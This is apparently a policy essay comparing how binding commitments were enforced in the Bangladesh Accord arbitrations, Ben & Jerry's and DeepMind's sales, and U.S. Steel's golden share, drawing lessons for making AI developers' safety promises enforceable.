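IndustriALL and UNI, two global union federations that had signed the Accord, began an arbitration against one brand in July 2016 and against another in October. They alleged that the brands had not made suppliers meet repair deadlines and had not agreed terms that let suppliers pay for the work. Levine and Ambast (2020), in *The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations*, report that the unions asked for hazardous-duty pay for workers and for the repair costs of hundreds of factories to be placed in escrow, where a third party would hold the money until it was needed.

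The arbitration clause had serious gaps. It did not specify the legal seat of the arbitration, which country's law applied, or who would choose the presiding arbitrator if the two sides disagreed, as they did. The parties settled most of this by agreement and took the cases to the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, an intergovernmental body that administers such disputes. They never agreed on the law. The brands wanted Bangladeshi law and the unions wanted Dutch law. Less cooperative defendants could have used each gap to delay the cases. When brands and unions renewed the Accord in 2018, they specified The Hague, the Permanent Court and Dutch law.

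The brands also wanted the existence of the cases kept secret, because disclosure might irreparably damage their reputations. In September 2017 the tribunal ruled that the claims could go ahead and that the public could know about them, but it withheld the brands' names. Both brands settled before the hearing planned for March 2018. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) dates the settlement announcements to 15 December 2017 and 18 January 2018.

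The second brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, according to IndustriALL, and $300,000 to a fund that the two federations had set up for supply-chain workers. For the other case, IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration* mentions "substantial funds" for repairs. Both brands had met their settlement terms by July 2018, when the tribunal closed the cases.

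The second brand's $2 million comes to at most about $13,000 a factory. Even with the payment to the union fund, it is less than the $2.5 million that the largest buyers could owe in ordinary contributions over five years. Anonymity also spared the brand most of the damage to its reputation. A brand that neglected its duties still risked a much larger award, since the unions had asked for the repair costs of hundreds of factories. But the tribunal never ruled on whether either brand had broken the contract, so the cases did not establish how much a brand would have to pay for a breach or test whether national courts would enforce an award. The process was also slow. The tribunal did not close the cases until two months after the renewed Accord had replaced the original.

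### The Alliance's alternative

The Alliance had no union representatives in its governance. Anupindi's committee found that Alliance members committed for only two years and faced penalties, and possibly a public notice, if they left. The members set aside money for affordable loans to factories but took on no direct obligation to take part in repairs.

The Alliance nevertheless described itself as legally binding, in a statement reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Alliance for Bangladesh Workers Safety*. To make its case, it said it had trained nearly 1.6 million workers in fire safety and set up a confidential 24-hour helpline. A press release quoted in Fibre2Fashion's *Alliance to form joint entity for safety in factories* called the Alliance's progress "a model for other countries to follow".

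Another argument for a weaker contract is that more companies will sign it. Some firms hesitated to join the Accord because they feared litigation, according to Boston Global Forum's *Workplace Safety In Bangladesh (B)*. If a large American retailer would otherwise have signed nothing, the Alliance protected workers whom the Accord would have missed.

The members could also improve their own rules. The Michigan committee had criticised the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety for not guaranteeing workers' right to refuse dangerous work, and the Alliance's *Members Agreement Amendment 1* (2014) added a version of that right from 1 April 2014. But the members made this change by agreement among themselves, without needing any union's consent, and companies that can strengthen a commitment this way can usually also weaken it.

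### What happened to the factories

The published repair rates do not show the Accord ahead of the Alliance. FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord update* reports the Accord's progress in November 2017, and the Clean Clothes Campaign, which supported the Accord, gives a later repair rate of 89%. The Alliance's final figures are in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2018). Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved* gives the record of a third group of factories, which the Bangladeshi government supervised.

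| Programme | Date | Repairs completed | Factories fully repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accord | November 2017 | 80% | 120 of more than 1,600 |
| Alliance | December 2018 | 93% | 428 |
| Government | February 2018 | more than half, at 14% of factories | 21 of 754 |

The Alliance had an extra year in this comparison, and it had also removed 178 factories from its list for lack of progress. Removing the worst factories raises the average correction rate. For example, if 178 of 700 factories left with half their faults uncorrected and the other 522 corrected 93% of theirs, the rate for all 700 would be 82%, assuming every factory had the same number of faults. The Accord's brands also had to drop factories that refused to cooperate, so its rate may be too high for the same reason.

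In early 2014, more than 300 factories, over two-fifths of the Alliance's total, did business with members of both programmes. According to Just Style, the Alliance said some of these factories were making their repairs under the Accord. The Accord may therefore have contributed to some of the Alliance's success. The Alliance's smaller group of large retailers may also have bought more from each factory, which would have given them more influence over it.

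The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Five Years After Rana Plaza* (2018) concluded that the brands' efforts had made factories safer, although thousands of other buildings still needed repairs. The *Interim Report* (2018) of the Garment Supply Chain Governance Project, a university research project, found that garment workers reported improvements. Neither finding shows how much arbitration contributed. Anner's *Binding Power* (2018) uses the history of voluntary schemes to argue against them, noting that more than two decades of such schemes had left workers with poor conditions and chronic violations of their rights.

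Both groups of brands could threaten to stop buying from an unsafe factory, and both got far more repairs done than the government did. The government's factories may have been harder cases, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the buyers' threat mattered. There is only weak evidence that arbitration raised the repair rate further. Arbitration was aimed at the brands, and its clearest effect was that two of them paid for repairs after the unions took them to a tribunal.

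### Pushed out of direct operation

Neither the factory owners nor the Bangladeshi government had signed the Accord, but its inspectors could not work without their cooperation. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh Accord on Fire & Building safety to cease operations in country* (2018) reported that a Bangladeshi court had ordered the Accord's local office to close, and that it would have to shut at the end of November 2018 unless the government granted an extension. According to the timeline in Sheng Lu Fashion's *Rana Plaza six years on* (2019), the next hearing was postponed to January 2019, by which time a government department had taken over safety work at 100 of the factories.

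The factory owners' association eventually agreed to let the Accord operate for another 281 days. On 1 June 2020 a new body, the RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability Council, took over the Accord's staff and inspections. The owners' association held a third of the seats on the council's board, according to Eastern Eye's *Retailers, unions agree to extend Bangladesh workers safety accord by 3 months*.

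The unions feared that the council would not bind individual brands. The International Accord, a new contract between brands and unions that took effect in September 2021, dealt with this by keeping the brands open to legal action, as The Fashion Law's *As Brands Adopt New Bangladesh Accord* explained. But the unions' evidence for a case now comes from the council, which the factory owners help to run. If the council became lenient, a breach would be harder to prove.

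The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, and most of its members planned to monitor their suppliers through a local organisation. The International Accord had 300 signatory brands by September 2026, the most for any version of the agreement. This counts in favour of binding contracts, although the brands willing to sign one may have been more committed from the start.

Thirteen years after the Rana Plaza collapse, the repairs are unfinished. The RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) covers 156,325 faults in 1,773 factories. By the end of June, inspectors had verified that 81% of the faults were corrected. The rate was 55% for fire alarms and detectors and 52% for sprinklers and other fire-suppression systems. The overall rate was previously 89%, but the council changed its method in January 2026, so the lower figure does not mean that conditions in the factories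 have worsened. About 18,000 faults from first inspections still lacked verified repairs, though some may be in factories that joined recently.

Many workers remain outside the system. In 2025 at least 16 people died in a fire at a garment factory and chemical warehouse in Mirpur, Dhaka, where exits were locked. No signatory to the Bangladesh programme had listed the premises as a supplier, according to the International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* (2026) and its related updates. The programme's current agreement expires on 31 December 2026, and in April the brands and unions were preparing to negotiate its renewal. The Accord had also paused a plan to extend its complaints system beyond safety to matters such as wages.

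### A counterparty with a motive to sue

The unions had standing to bring the arbitrations because they had signed the contract. Individual workers, who had not signed it, could complain to the inspector but could not bring a brand before the tribunal.

The unions could also afford to bring the cases because the law firm Covington & Burling represented them for free and the arbitrators accepted reduced hourly rates. IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* credits the free representation with making both settlements possible.

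The unions wanted to sue because they exist to protect workers, and workers had died. Their right to sue also let them settle, and their interests did not match the workers' exactly, since one settlement paid $300,000 into the unions' own fund. Nothing suggests that this affected what they accepted for the factories.

No agreement among AI developers appears to include an outside party with a comparable right to enforce it. Developers' safety pledges to governments are mostly voluntary. A binding contract among developers would resemble the Alliance more than the Accord. Each company would have the standing and money to sue, and one that had delayed its own model for safety tests would have a motive to sue a rival that skipped them. But a developer that expected to want the same leniency next year might not complain, and if all of them wanted to move faster, they could rewrite the contract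 together. Adding a safety nonprofit or a staff union as a party could prevent this if the contract required its consent to any change and gave it access to the test results and money for lawyers.

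## Promises made in a company sale: Ben & Jerry's and DeepMind

The founders of a company with a social mission can make a buyer promise to protect that mission, but someone must be able to enforce the promise after the sale. The company itself may struggle to do so, because the buyer then owns it. The unions that took clothing brands to arbitration over Bangladesh, by contrast, were independent of the brands.

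The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's and the London AI laboratory DeepMind both attached conditions to their sales. Ben & Jerry's long contract is now public, but most of DeepMind's terms remain private.

### The agreement with Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and used it to campaign on subjects such as Cold War spending. In April 2000 Unilever (2000) announced that it would buy the company for $326 million. Neither founder favoured the sale, according to The Seattle Times' *$326 million persuades Ben & Jerry's to sell out* (2000), but shareholders were pressing them to accept an offer nearly 25% above the market price.

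Cohen later submitted the merger agreement to a federal court (*Declaration of Ben Cohen*, 2022). The agreement gave the new subsidiary a board of 11: seven independent directors, two directors chosen by a firm called Meadowbrook Lane, the chief executive and one Unilever appointee. Directors served one-year terms. Each group named the candidates for its own seats, and Unilever had to elect them. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to in writing. The independent directors could therefore keep choosing their own successors indefinitely.

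The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the brand's integrity. It could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing product standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark if a majority reasonably judged the step inconsistent with the brand.

Unilever kept most of the other powers. It hired and fired the chief executive after consulting a board committee, and its version of the annual business plan prevailed if the two sides could not agree. Ben & Jerry's had to give at least $1.1 million a year to charity for ten years, with increases for inflation and sales. After that it had to keep giving unless Unilever reasonably found the work of the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charitable arm, unacceptable.

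The agreement was much weaker on enforcement. Two board members, Henry Morgan and Jeffrey Furman, could sue Unilever, but they had to act jointly, and their right covered only staff benefits, jobs, a living wage, the company's presence in Vermont and a $5 million fund for small suppliers and similar businesses. This was narrower than the right Food Online (2000) reported, which was to sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, to keep the social mission unhampered. Individual directors could sue over board appointments and removals. The contract gave no outsider a right to sue over the clauses on the social mission and the brand, so on its face only Ben & Jerry's itself, which Unilever was about to own, could enforce them.

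Unilever's chief counsel at the time, Ronald Soiefer, nevertheless described the board as permanent, saying, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The quotation appears in the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), which the foundation filed jointly with the independent directors. The brief is one side's case, and much of what outsiders know about the later disputes comes from it. According to the brief, the board used its powers for two decades to prevent the closure of a Vermont factory, resist cheaper ingredients and keep out genetically modified ones.

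### The West Bank

In 2021 the Ben & Jerry's board decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever supported the decision at first, according to the directors, but the decision soon became expensive. Fortune (2022) reported that investors had sued Unilever for allegedly misleading them about it. Ben & Jerry's Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, had also sued, claiming that the company had illegally ended a 34-year business relationship.

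In June 2022 Unilever sold Ben & Jerry's Israeli business to Zinger without the consent of Ben & Jerry's board, which allowed him to keep selling in the West Bank. The board's veto covered licensing by the chief executive, but Unilever had made this deal itself. The board voted 5–2 to sue, with the two Unilever appointees against. Unilever replied that it had the right to make the sale and that the deal had already closed.

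The board asked for an injunction, a court order to halt the deal. The merger agreement seemed to support the request, because both sides had agreed in it that any breach would cause irreparable damage, which a court normally requires before granting an injunction. But Judge Andrew Carter refused on 22 August 2022 because Ben & Jerry's had failed to show that it would suffer irreparable harm, Just Food reported.

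The two sides settled that December. Zinger said his agreement with Unilever had not changed, according to The Algemeiner's *Unilever Resolves Litigation With Ben & Jerry's Independent Board Over Israel Dispute* (2022). In the directors' account, Unilever promised to respect the board's authority, including over public statements on the social mission. It also promised $5 million to organisations chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and $2 million a year for at least ten years to Canaan Fair Trade, which supports Palestinian farmers.

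The contract delayed Unilever for about a year and then led it to promise $25 million, but did not keep the ice cream out of the West Bank. Apart from the money, the board received only another promise about the authority that Unilever had just overridden.

### Statements about Gaza and Trump

The board sued again in November 2024. It claimed that Unilever had stopped Ben & Jerry's from publicly calling for a ceasefire in Gaza on four occasions, and had threatened to dismantle the board and sue its members (Fortune, 2024). The directors later added that Peter ter Kulve, who ran Unilever's ice cream business, had blocked a post about the minimum wage, healthcare, abortion and climate change for Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Ter Kulve allegedly objected because the post mentioned Trump.

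Unilever denied censoring the company. It said it had made "concerted efforts" to resolve its differences with the board (quoted in Fortune, 2025). It could also point to the contract, which made it responsible for finances, operations and everything else not assigned to the board. A statement on a war can affect sales of ice cream and the parent company's other products, so the board's responsibilities overlap with Unilever's.

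The chief executive, David Stever, answered to both sides, but only Unilever could dismiss him. According to the brief, ter Kulve told him in February 2024 to "fix your board" or lose either the board or his job, and his performance review criticised him for giving in to the board. In March 2025 Unilever told the directors it meant to replace him and gave them four days to respond. The directors called this a breach of the duty to consult in good faith. Unilever said Stever had resigned voluntarily. Even if the directors were right, the contract entitled them only to a better consultation, and Unilever could then still have replaced him.

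Unilever also controlled the money. According to the brief, the foundation had received more than $68 million over 24 years without an audit. In 2025 Unilever demanded an audit and withheld most of that May's payment until the audit was over.

Greenfield resigned in September 2025 after 47 years. *Jerry of Ben & Jerry's quits, claiming Unilever has destroyed 'independence'* (Chapman, 2025) reports his complaint that Unilever had stifled the company's freedom to speak on social issues. Unilever's reputation served as a bond for its promises, and resigning was a way to damage that reputation, since customers who had bought the ice cream for its politics now heard from a founder that the company was no longer free to express them.

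### Magnum and the board's seats

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, with ter Kulve as chief executive, and kept a stake of just under 20%. According to Ben & Jerry's directors, Magnum had told investors that the spin-off would not change how Ben & Jerry's was governed. Within ten days Magnum adopted new eligibility rules for the Ben & Jerry's board, including a nine-year limit on service that counted years already served. Mittal, a director since 2008, had to leave at once, and two others had to leave by the end of the year. Magnum also refused to seat the directors' nominee, Chris Miller, a former head of Ben & Jerry's social mission.

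The owner could not remove a director without a request from the other independent directors, and none had made one. The directors argue that disqualifying a director amounts to removing them. Magnum said that its changes were "wholly aligned with the merger agreement" and with ordinary corporate governance, according to ARY News' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*.

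The 2000 agreement set no term limit, and its only definition of an ineligible director concerned people who had opposed the sale. On the text alone, the directors seem to have the better argument, although term limits are common and there is a reasonable case for them on a board that chooses its own members. If Magnum wins, the clause that protected directors from removal will have depended on rules the owner could rewrite.

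The argument also became personal. Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026) reported Mittal's claim that Unilever had tried to intimidate her into leaving. Magnum accused her of fostering a toxic culture, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026).

### Who was allowed to sue

On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the board's lawsuit and part of an eighth. The dismissed claims mostly concerned how Ben & Jerry's operates, according to *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* (Stempel, 2026). Castel held that neither the independent directors nor the foundation had a right to sue on the company's behalf, writing that the board's powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's" (DairyReporter, *Judge dismisses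 most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026). He did not decide whether Unilever had censored anyone, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case has to assume that the allegations are true.

The directors had warned that this reading would make their rights depend on Unilever policing itself. Castel acknowledged that the clauses giving the board authority were in tension with those limiting its power to sue, but he followed the wording. There was therefore almost no chance that a court would punish a breach of the mission clauses. Nobody could be sure of that before 2026, and the doubt may have helped the board get its settlement in 2022.

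The surviving claims fit the same pattern. Former directors can challenge the new eligibility rules, and the 2000 contract had let individual directors sue over board seats. They can also sue on their own behalf over $2.5 million and the payments for Palestinian farmers that they say Unilever still owes under the 2022 settlement. Magnum, which replaced Unilever as the main defendant, welcomed the ruling and said Ben & Jerry's was thriving.

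Days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation entirely. *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reported that Cohen called the appointments improper, while a company spokesperson said they gave Ben & Jerry's the governance the merger agreement required. *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) reported that the new directors have experience in civil rights, social justice and free speech, so they may turn out to be independent-minded. But the old board did not choose them, and its right to choose new directors had made it independent of the owner.

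Cohen has asked Magnum to sell Ben & Jerry's to investors who share its values and has threatened a boycott of all Magnum's brands, according to Magic Baltimore's *Ben & Jerry's sold for $326 million with 1 condition*. Brady's *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (2026) notes that he was still campaigning in December.

### DeepMind's private terms

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Neither company has published the contract, so almost everything known about its conditions comes from press reports, commentary and *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. One review of the book mentions two conditions, a degree of independence from Google and a headquarters in London. Another review, on the forum LessWrong, describes Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder, as the DeepMind leader most eager to press Google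 for an ethics and safety board. Reports of the sale also mentioned a ban on military uses of DeepMind's technology.

DeepMind declined to reveal who sat on the ethics board, so outsiders could not ask its members whether they had met, what they had reviewed or whether they could veto anything. Google's reputation was at little risk if the board did nothing, because nobody outside would have known.

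The founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. According to The Verge Today, Parmy Olson of The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had suggested giving DeepMind a nonprofit's legal structure. They reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build. Google rejected the plan, and DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that the talks were over.

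By 2021 the founders were asking for control rights that Google had no need to give. They could have refused to sell in 2014, but now Google owned the company and was covering its large losses. Their remaining leverage was probably the threat that they and their researchers would leave.

Google also had more to lose by granting DeepMind independence after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because it needed DeepMind's researchers for its own products. "This is wartime," Hassabis told Mallaby. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined unit.

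The reported military condition was no more effective. Google withdrew its own public pledge on weapons in 2025. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a commentary from July 2026, describes the account of a researcher who resigned after failing to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. The commentary treats this as the outcome that Hassabis's condition of sale was meant to prevent. Without seeing the contract, outsiders cannot tell whether this breached the condition, which could have expired, been waived by Hassabis, or might never have covered models that Google developed after the merger.

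The headquarters did stay in London. That condition cost Google little, and anyone could check it.

### Publicity, standing and control

| | Ben & Jerry's | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Full text in court records | Known only from reports |
| Who could sue | Directors, over board seats; two named directors, over jobs and benefits; only the company itself, over its mission | Unknown |
| Money | Unilever had the last word on the business plan and could object to the foundation's work | Google covered the losses |
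| Staff | Unilever chose the chief executive | Hassabis stayed in charge, as a Google executive |
| Outcome | A settlement, then a lawsuit that is still running | No known lawsuit; merged into Google in 2023 |

Ben & Jerry's detailed contract did more than DeepMind's private one. It gave the Ben & Jerry's directors a text to cite in public and in court, a promised $25 million, and a claim over their seats that has so far survived. It also helped them hold out for more than four years after the decision on the West Bank. DeepMind's founders may have won unreported concessions inside Google, but their bid for legal independence had no visible result.

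Publicity could not make up for the missing right to sue over the social mission. The Ben & Jerry's agreement did let two directors sue, at Unilever's expense, to enforce the clauses on jobs. Extending that right to the social mission, and to the two directors' successors, would have taken a sentence or two, though Unilever might have refused or offered less for the company. Another sentence could have required the board's consent for any change the owner made to the rules on who could be a director.

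The sellers could also have asked for the charitable money in advance. An endowment of $27.5 million, about 8% of the sale price, would have paid the original $1.1 million a year indefinitely if it earned 4% above inflation. Unlike the payments under the contract, these would not have grown with sales, but Unilever could not have withheld them during an audit.

Even with an endowment, the Ben & Jerry's board could not have published a statement about Gaza without its own staff and a way to speak in the company's name. The agreement gave control of both to a chief executive whom Unilever could fire.

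## Golden shares: U.S. Steel and earlier privatisations

A golden share gives an outsider, usually a government, a veto written into the company's charter. This avoids the problem at Ben & Jerry's, where nobody independent of Unilever could sue to protect the social mission.

The charter creates a special class of stock, often a single share, and lists the decisions the company cannot take without the holder's written consent. The holder has few or no other voting rights. Deleting an item from the list also requires the holder's consent, since otherwise the ordinary shareholders could vote to remove the veto. The charter also specifies whether the holder can transfer the share and when, if ever, it expires. If transfers were allowed, a government short of money could sell its veto to a bidder the veto was meant to block.

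A decision that ignores a golden share may have no legal effect, whereas a company that breaks a contract usually owes damages. U.S. Steel's charter makes any act without the required consent "null and void", according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*. This works well against a merger, which needs legal validity to take effect. It works less well against a plant closure, because voiding the decision does not restart a furnace that has gone cold, so the holder would need to act quickly.

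### British and European golden shares

From the early 1980s the British government kept golden shares in many of the state companies it sold, including British Telecom, Jaguar and Rolls-Royce. The share typically had a face value of £1 and protected a rule that nobody could own more than 15% of the company. A bidder could not get the rule scrapped without the minister's consent, even with the support of every other shareholder.

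Ministers seldom used these vetoes. When BP bid for the oil company Britoil in the winter of 1987–88, the government threatened to use its share, then accepted assurances from BP about its business in Scotland and let the takeover go ahead. The share in Jaguar was due to last until the end of 1990. Jaguar's managers were relying on it while they negotiated a limited partnership with General Motors, but in October 1989 the government announced that it would give the share up early, and Ford bought the whole company for £1.6 billion. The shares in the regional electricity companies of England and Wales expired in March 1995, and bidders bought most of the twelve companies within three years. In 1996, however, ministers made clear that they would use their share in the generator National Power to stop an American bid.

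The record understates the effect of golden shares, since they probably deterred some bidders from trying. But Jaguar's share did not prevent a takeover, which was its purpose. The government had made no promise that Jaguar's managers or workers could enforce, and by 1989 it preferred to let the sale go ahead.

The European Court of Justice objected instead that governments might use golden shares too freely. In a series of rulings from 2002, it held that such shares restricted the free movement of capital, because investors would hesitate to buy into a company whose decisions a minister could block at will. It ruled against France over the oil company Elf-Aquitaine in 2002 and against Britain over the airport operator BAA in 2003. Belgium won its case because its government could oppose only certain decisions about strategic energy networks, within fixed deadlines and for stated reasons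 that a court could review.

Some governments still hold golden shares, particularly in defence companies. Examples include Britain's share in BAE Systems and France's in Thales (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025, *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*).

### What Nippon Steel promised

Japan's Nippon Steel agreed in December 2023 to buy U.S. Steel for $14.9 billion. Steelworkers had reason to doubt any promise about the older mills. U.S. Steel had stopped making iron in Michigan in 2021 and in Illinois in 2023, laying off about 4,000 people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nippon Steel’s Acquisition of U.S. Steel* (2026). In 2024 it put 72% of its capital spending into mini mills, which melt scrap and need fewer workers. The national union feared that Nippon would continue this shift away from the older mills, although local union leaders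 said that 95% of their members supported the sale.

President Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025. President Trump, who had also opposed it, approved it that June after Nippon increased its investment pledges and both companies signed a national security agreement with the government. The agreement is confidential, but the companies published a summary, and U.S. Steel's charter is public. Most of the vetoes match a promise in the summary:

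| What Nippon and U.S. Steel promised | What needs consent |
|---|---|
| About $11 billion of new investment by 2028 | Reducing the committed investment |
| A headquarters in Pittsburgh and incorporation in the US | Moving either, or changing the company's name |
| Enough American capacity to meet market demand | Closing or idling existing plants; moving production or jobs abroad |
| Freedom for U.S. Steel to seek action against imports | Certain decisions on trade |
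| No matching promise in the summary | Buying competing American businesses; certain decisions on labour and foreign sourcing |

The promise about imports matters because a Japanese owner might not want its subsidiary to ask for duties on Japanese steel. The companies also agreed that American citizens would hold the top management jobs and a majority of board seats. A committee of three independent directors supervises compliance and reports to both the government and the board.

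The golden share is one share of Class G stock, where the G stands for gold. Its holder can appoint and remove one director, but cannot transfer the share and receives no dividends. The law firm Cravath quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, calling the share "perpetual", but the veto over plant closures applies only before dates specified in the charter.

A veto alone cannot force a company to invest, for example by building a rolling mill. U.S. Steel's charter therefore sets out an investment plan of $10.8 billion for 2025 to 2028 and requires consent for the company to spend less.

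So far Nippon appears to be investing the money it promised. It first pledged at least $1 billion for the Mon Valley mills near Pittsburgh, and in June 2026 RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site, reported a plan to spend between $2 billion and $2.5 billion there. Davis (2026), in *Japan Attempts to Revive an American Industrial Icon*, describes workers clearing land for a new mill that November. The golden share may have had little effect on this spending, because tariffs on imported steel have made American capacity more valuable and Nippon may want to build anyway.

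### Granite City

The first test came within three months. In September 2025 U.S. Steel told the 800 workers at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop operations there in November. The plant had not made raw steel since 2023, when the company idled the last working blast furnace there, and now only processed slabs. U.S. Steel had similar processing lines in Pennsylvania and Indiana. It intended to keep paying the Granite City workers.

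Fortune (2025) reported that Lutnick telephoned U.S. Steel's chief executive, Dave Burritt, and told him that he would not allow the company to idle the plant and that Trump would use the golden share. Lutnick called the idea of paying people at an idle plant "nonsense". Within days the company reversed its decision and said it had found a way to keep processing slabs there.

Accounts differ on whether this counts as a veto. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, in the Harvard Law Review, treats it as one. The White House said it had blocked the plan "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority" (quoted in Transport Topics, 2025). The local member of Congress, Nikki Budzinski, credited political pressure. U.S. Steel gave way before anyone had to decide whether ending slab processing while keeping everyone on the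 payroll amounted to closing or idling the plant.

Keeping the promise also cost the company fairly little. It had already decided to pay the wages, so it mainly gave up whatever it would have saved by processing the slabs elsewhere. In December 2025 U.S. Steel announced that it would restart one of the plant's blast furnaces to meet demand. Nobody yet knows what would happen if a long slump made several plants unprofitable at once and the president had to choose between forcing the company to run them at a loss and letting it close them.

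### Whose veto it is

While Trump is president, the charter requires "the written consent of Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee". Under any other president, the Treasury and Commerce departments hold this power. When PublicSource, which published these terms, asked why, the White House replied that the share was "not granted to Trump specifically, but to whoever the president is", which contradicts the charter.

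Trump (2025) wrote to U.S. Steel's general counsel in November 2025 that he held the share. He delegated the consent powers to William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, and gave the board seat to David Shapiro, a lawyer in the same department. The companies had said the seat was for an independent director. Shapiro may be independent of Nippon, but he works for the administration and will lose the seat if he leaves government, unless Trump directs otherwise.

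The Harvard article makes the best case for the share. It argues that an ordinary security agreement sets fixed terms that may be wrong ten years later, whereas a veto lets the company explain to the government why a particular plant has to close. The government can impose a golden share only on a business that agrees to it, and many of the U.S. Steel share's terms had appeared in earlier security agreements. The article also predicts that legal challenges will fail, because courts cannot by statute review a president's finding that a takeover threatens national security and have little room to question the conditions attached.

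This flexibility is a weakness for anyone relying on the promise, because a president who can refuse a cut in the $11 billion can also permit one. A president could let Nippon spend $6 billion in exchange for a factory in a swing state or support for a trade deal, and the steelworkers, whom the promise was meant to protect, would have no vote. They cannot even read the whole agreement. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress may be able to question officials about how they enforce it, but that is much weaker than standing to sue.

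Critics have mostly worried about the opposite danger, that a president will use the share too much. The Council on Foreign Relations objected that some of the conditions had nothing to do with national security. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, compares Trump's intervention at Granite City with the French government's decision in 2015 to spend about $1.3 billion on extra Renault shares to defeat the board on voting rights. France had to buy its influence because those were ordinary shares, whereas the golden share let Trump intervene with only a telephone call from his Commerce Secretary.

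Both worries arise because the published terms give the holder no standard to apply. A president can punish a company by refusing consent, or grant consent as a favour, without breaching those terms. Belgium's government, by contrast, had to give reasons and defend them in court.

### Golden shares in AI developers

In 2026 American politicians and companies discussed public ownership of AI developers. The main proposals are for percentage stakes, not golden shares, although some commentators used that term. OpenAI suggested that it and other developers each give the government a 5% stake, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) explains that a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would take 50% of every "systemically important" AI company, including chipmakers, and pay the proceeds to the public. Sanders also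 wants democratic control over the companies' decisions, which half the voting shares would provide.

A golden share gives its holder a veto but has almost no financial value. OpenAI's proposal is nearly the reverse, because a 5% stake could be worth a lot but usually lets a shareholder block very little. Axios pointed out that the stake would give the government a financial interest in whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. If holding back a model cut OpenAI's value by $100 billion, the public stake would lose $5 billion. The federal government spends that much in less than a day, so the loss alone might not sway it. But Axios also reported that the shares could go into savings accounts for American citizens, and a president might give more weight to losses in millions of voters' accounts.

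No established body appears to have proposed a true golden share in an AI developer. *The Nationalization of AI Labs*, an undated web essay, lists one among several options and says it would carry a veto over "strategic decisions", a term it doesn't define. The government already has some of this power informally. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and Lutnick reportedly warned its chief executive, Sam Altman, not to release the model without approval, according to Tom's Hardware. A charter veto would bind even a developer that refused such a request.

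To secure a developer's safety promises, the list of decisions would have to include:

- releasing a model, or putting it to work inside the company, before it has passed the tests in the developer's safety framework
- weakening the framework itself
- selling or handing over a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model
- merging, moving abroad or changing the terms of the share

The developer's promises to do something, such as spending a given amount on safety research, could work like U.S. Steel's investment plan. The charter would fix the amount, and spending less would require consent.

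A breach by an AI developer would be much harder to detect than one by a steel company. Officials in Washington learned of the Granite City plan because U.S. Steel had to tell 800 people about it. A developer can start using a new model internally without any outsider noticing, so the golden share's holder would need its own inspectors or a director with access to test results. The holder would also have far more decisions to review, since an AI developer may release several models a year, while a steel company might move its headquarters once in a century. An under secretary with another full-time job could not examine each model.

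Who holds a golden share matters more than the list of decisions it can veto. A government that wants a model for its armed forces, or fears falling behind China, might consent to a release that the veto was meant to stop. It might also refuse consent because it disliked a model's political answers. An independent body would have fewer such motives, but it would need a secure income and a way of choosing its members that neither the company nor the president controlled. OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust already hold special shares of a related kind.

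Belgium's rules would help against a holder that blocked too much, but not against one that consented too easily, as the British government did with Jaguar. To guard against easy consent, the charter could delay any consent until 30 days after the holder had published its reasons, and give someone whom the promise protects the right to challenge it in court. Jaguar's managers had no such right, and after the government's announcement they could do little except negotiate with Ford.

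## OpenAI's nonprofit board and its investor contracts

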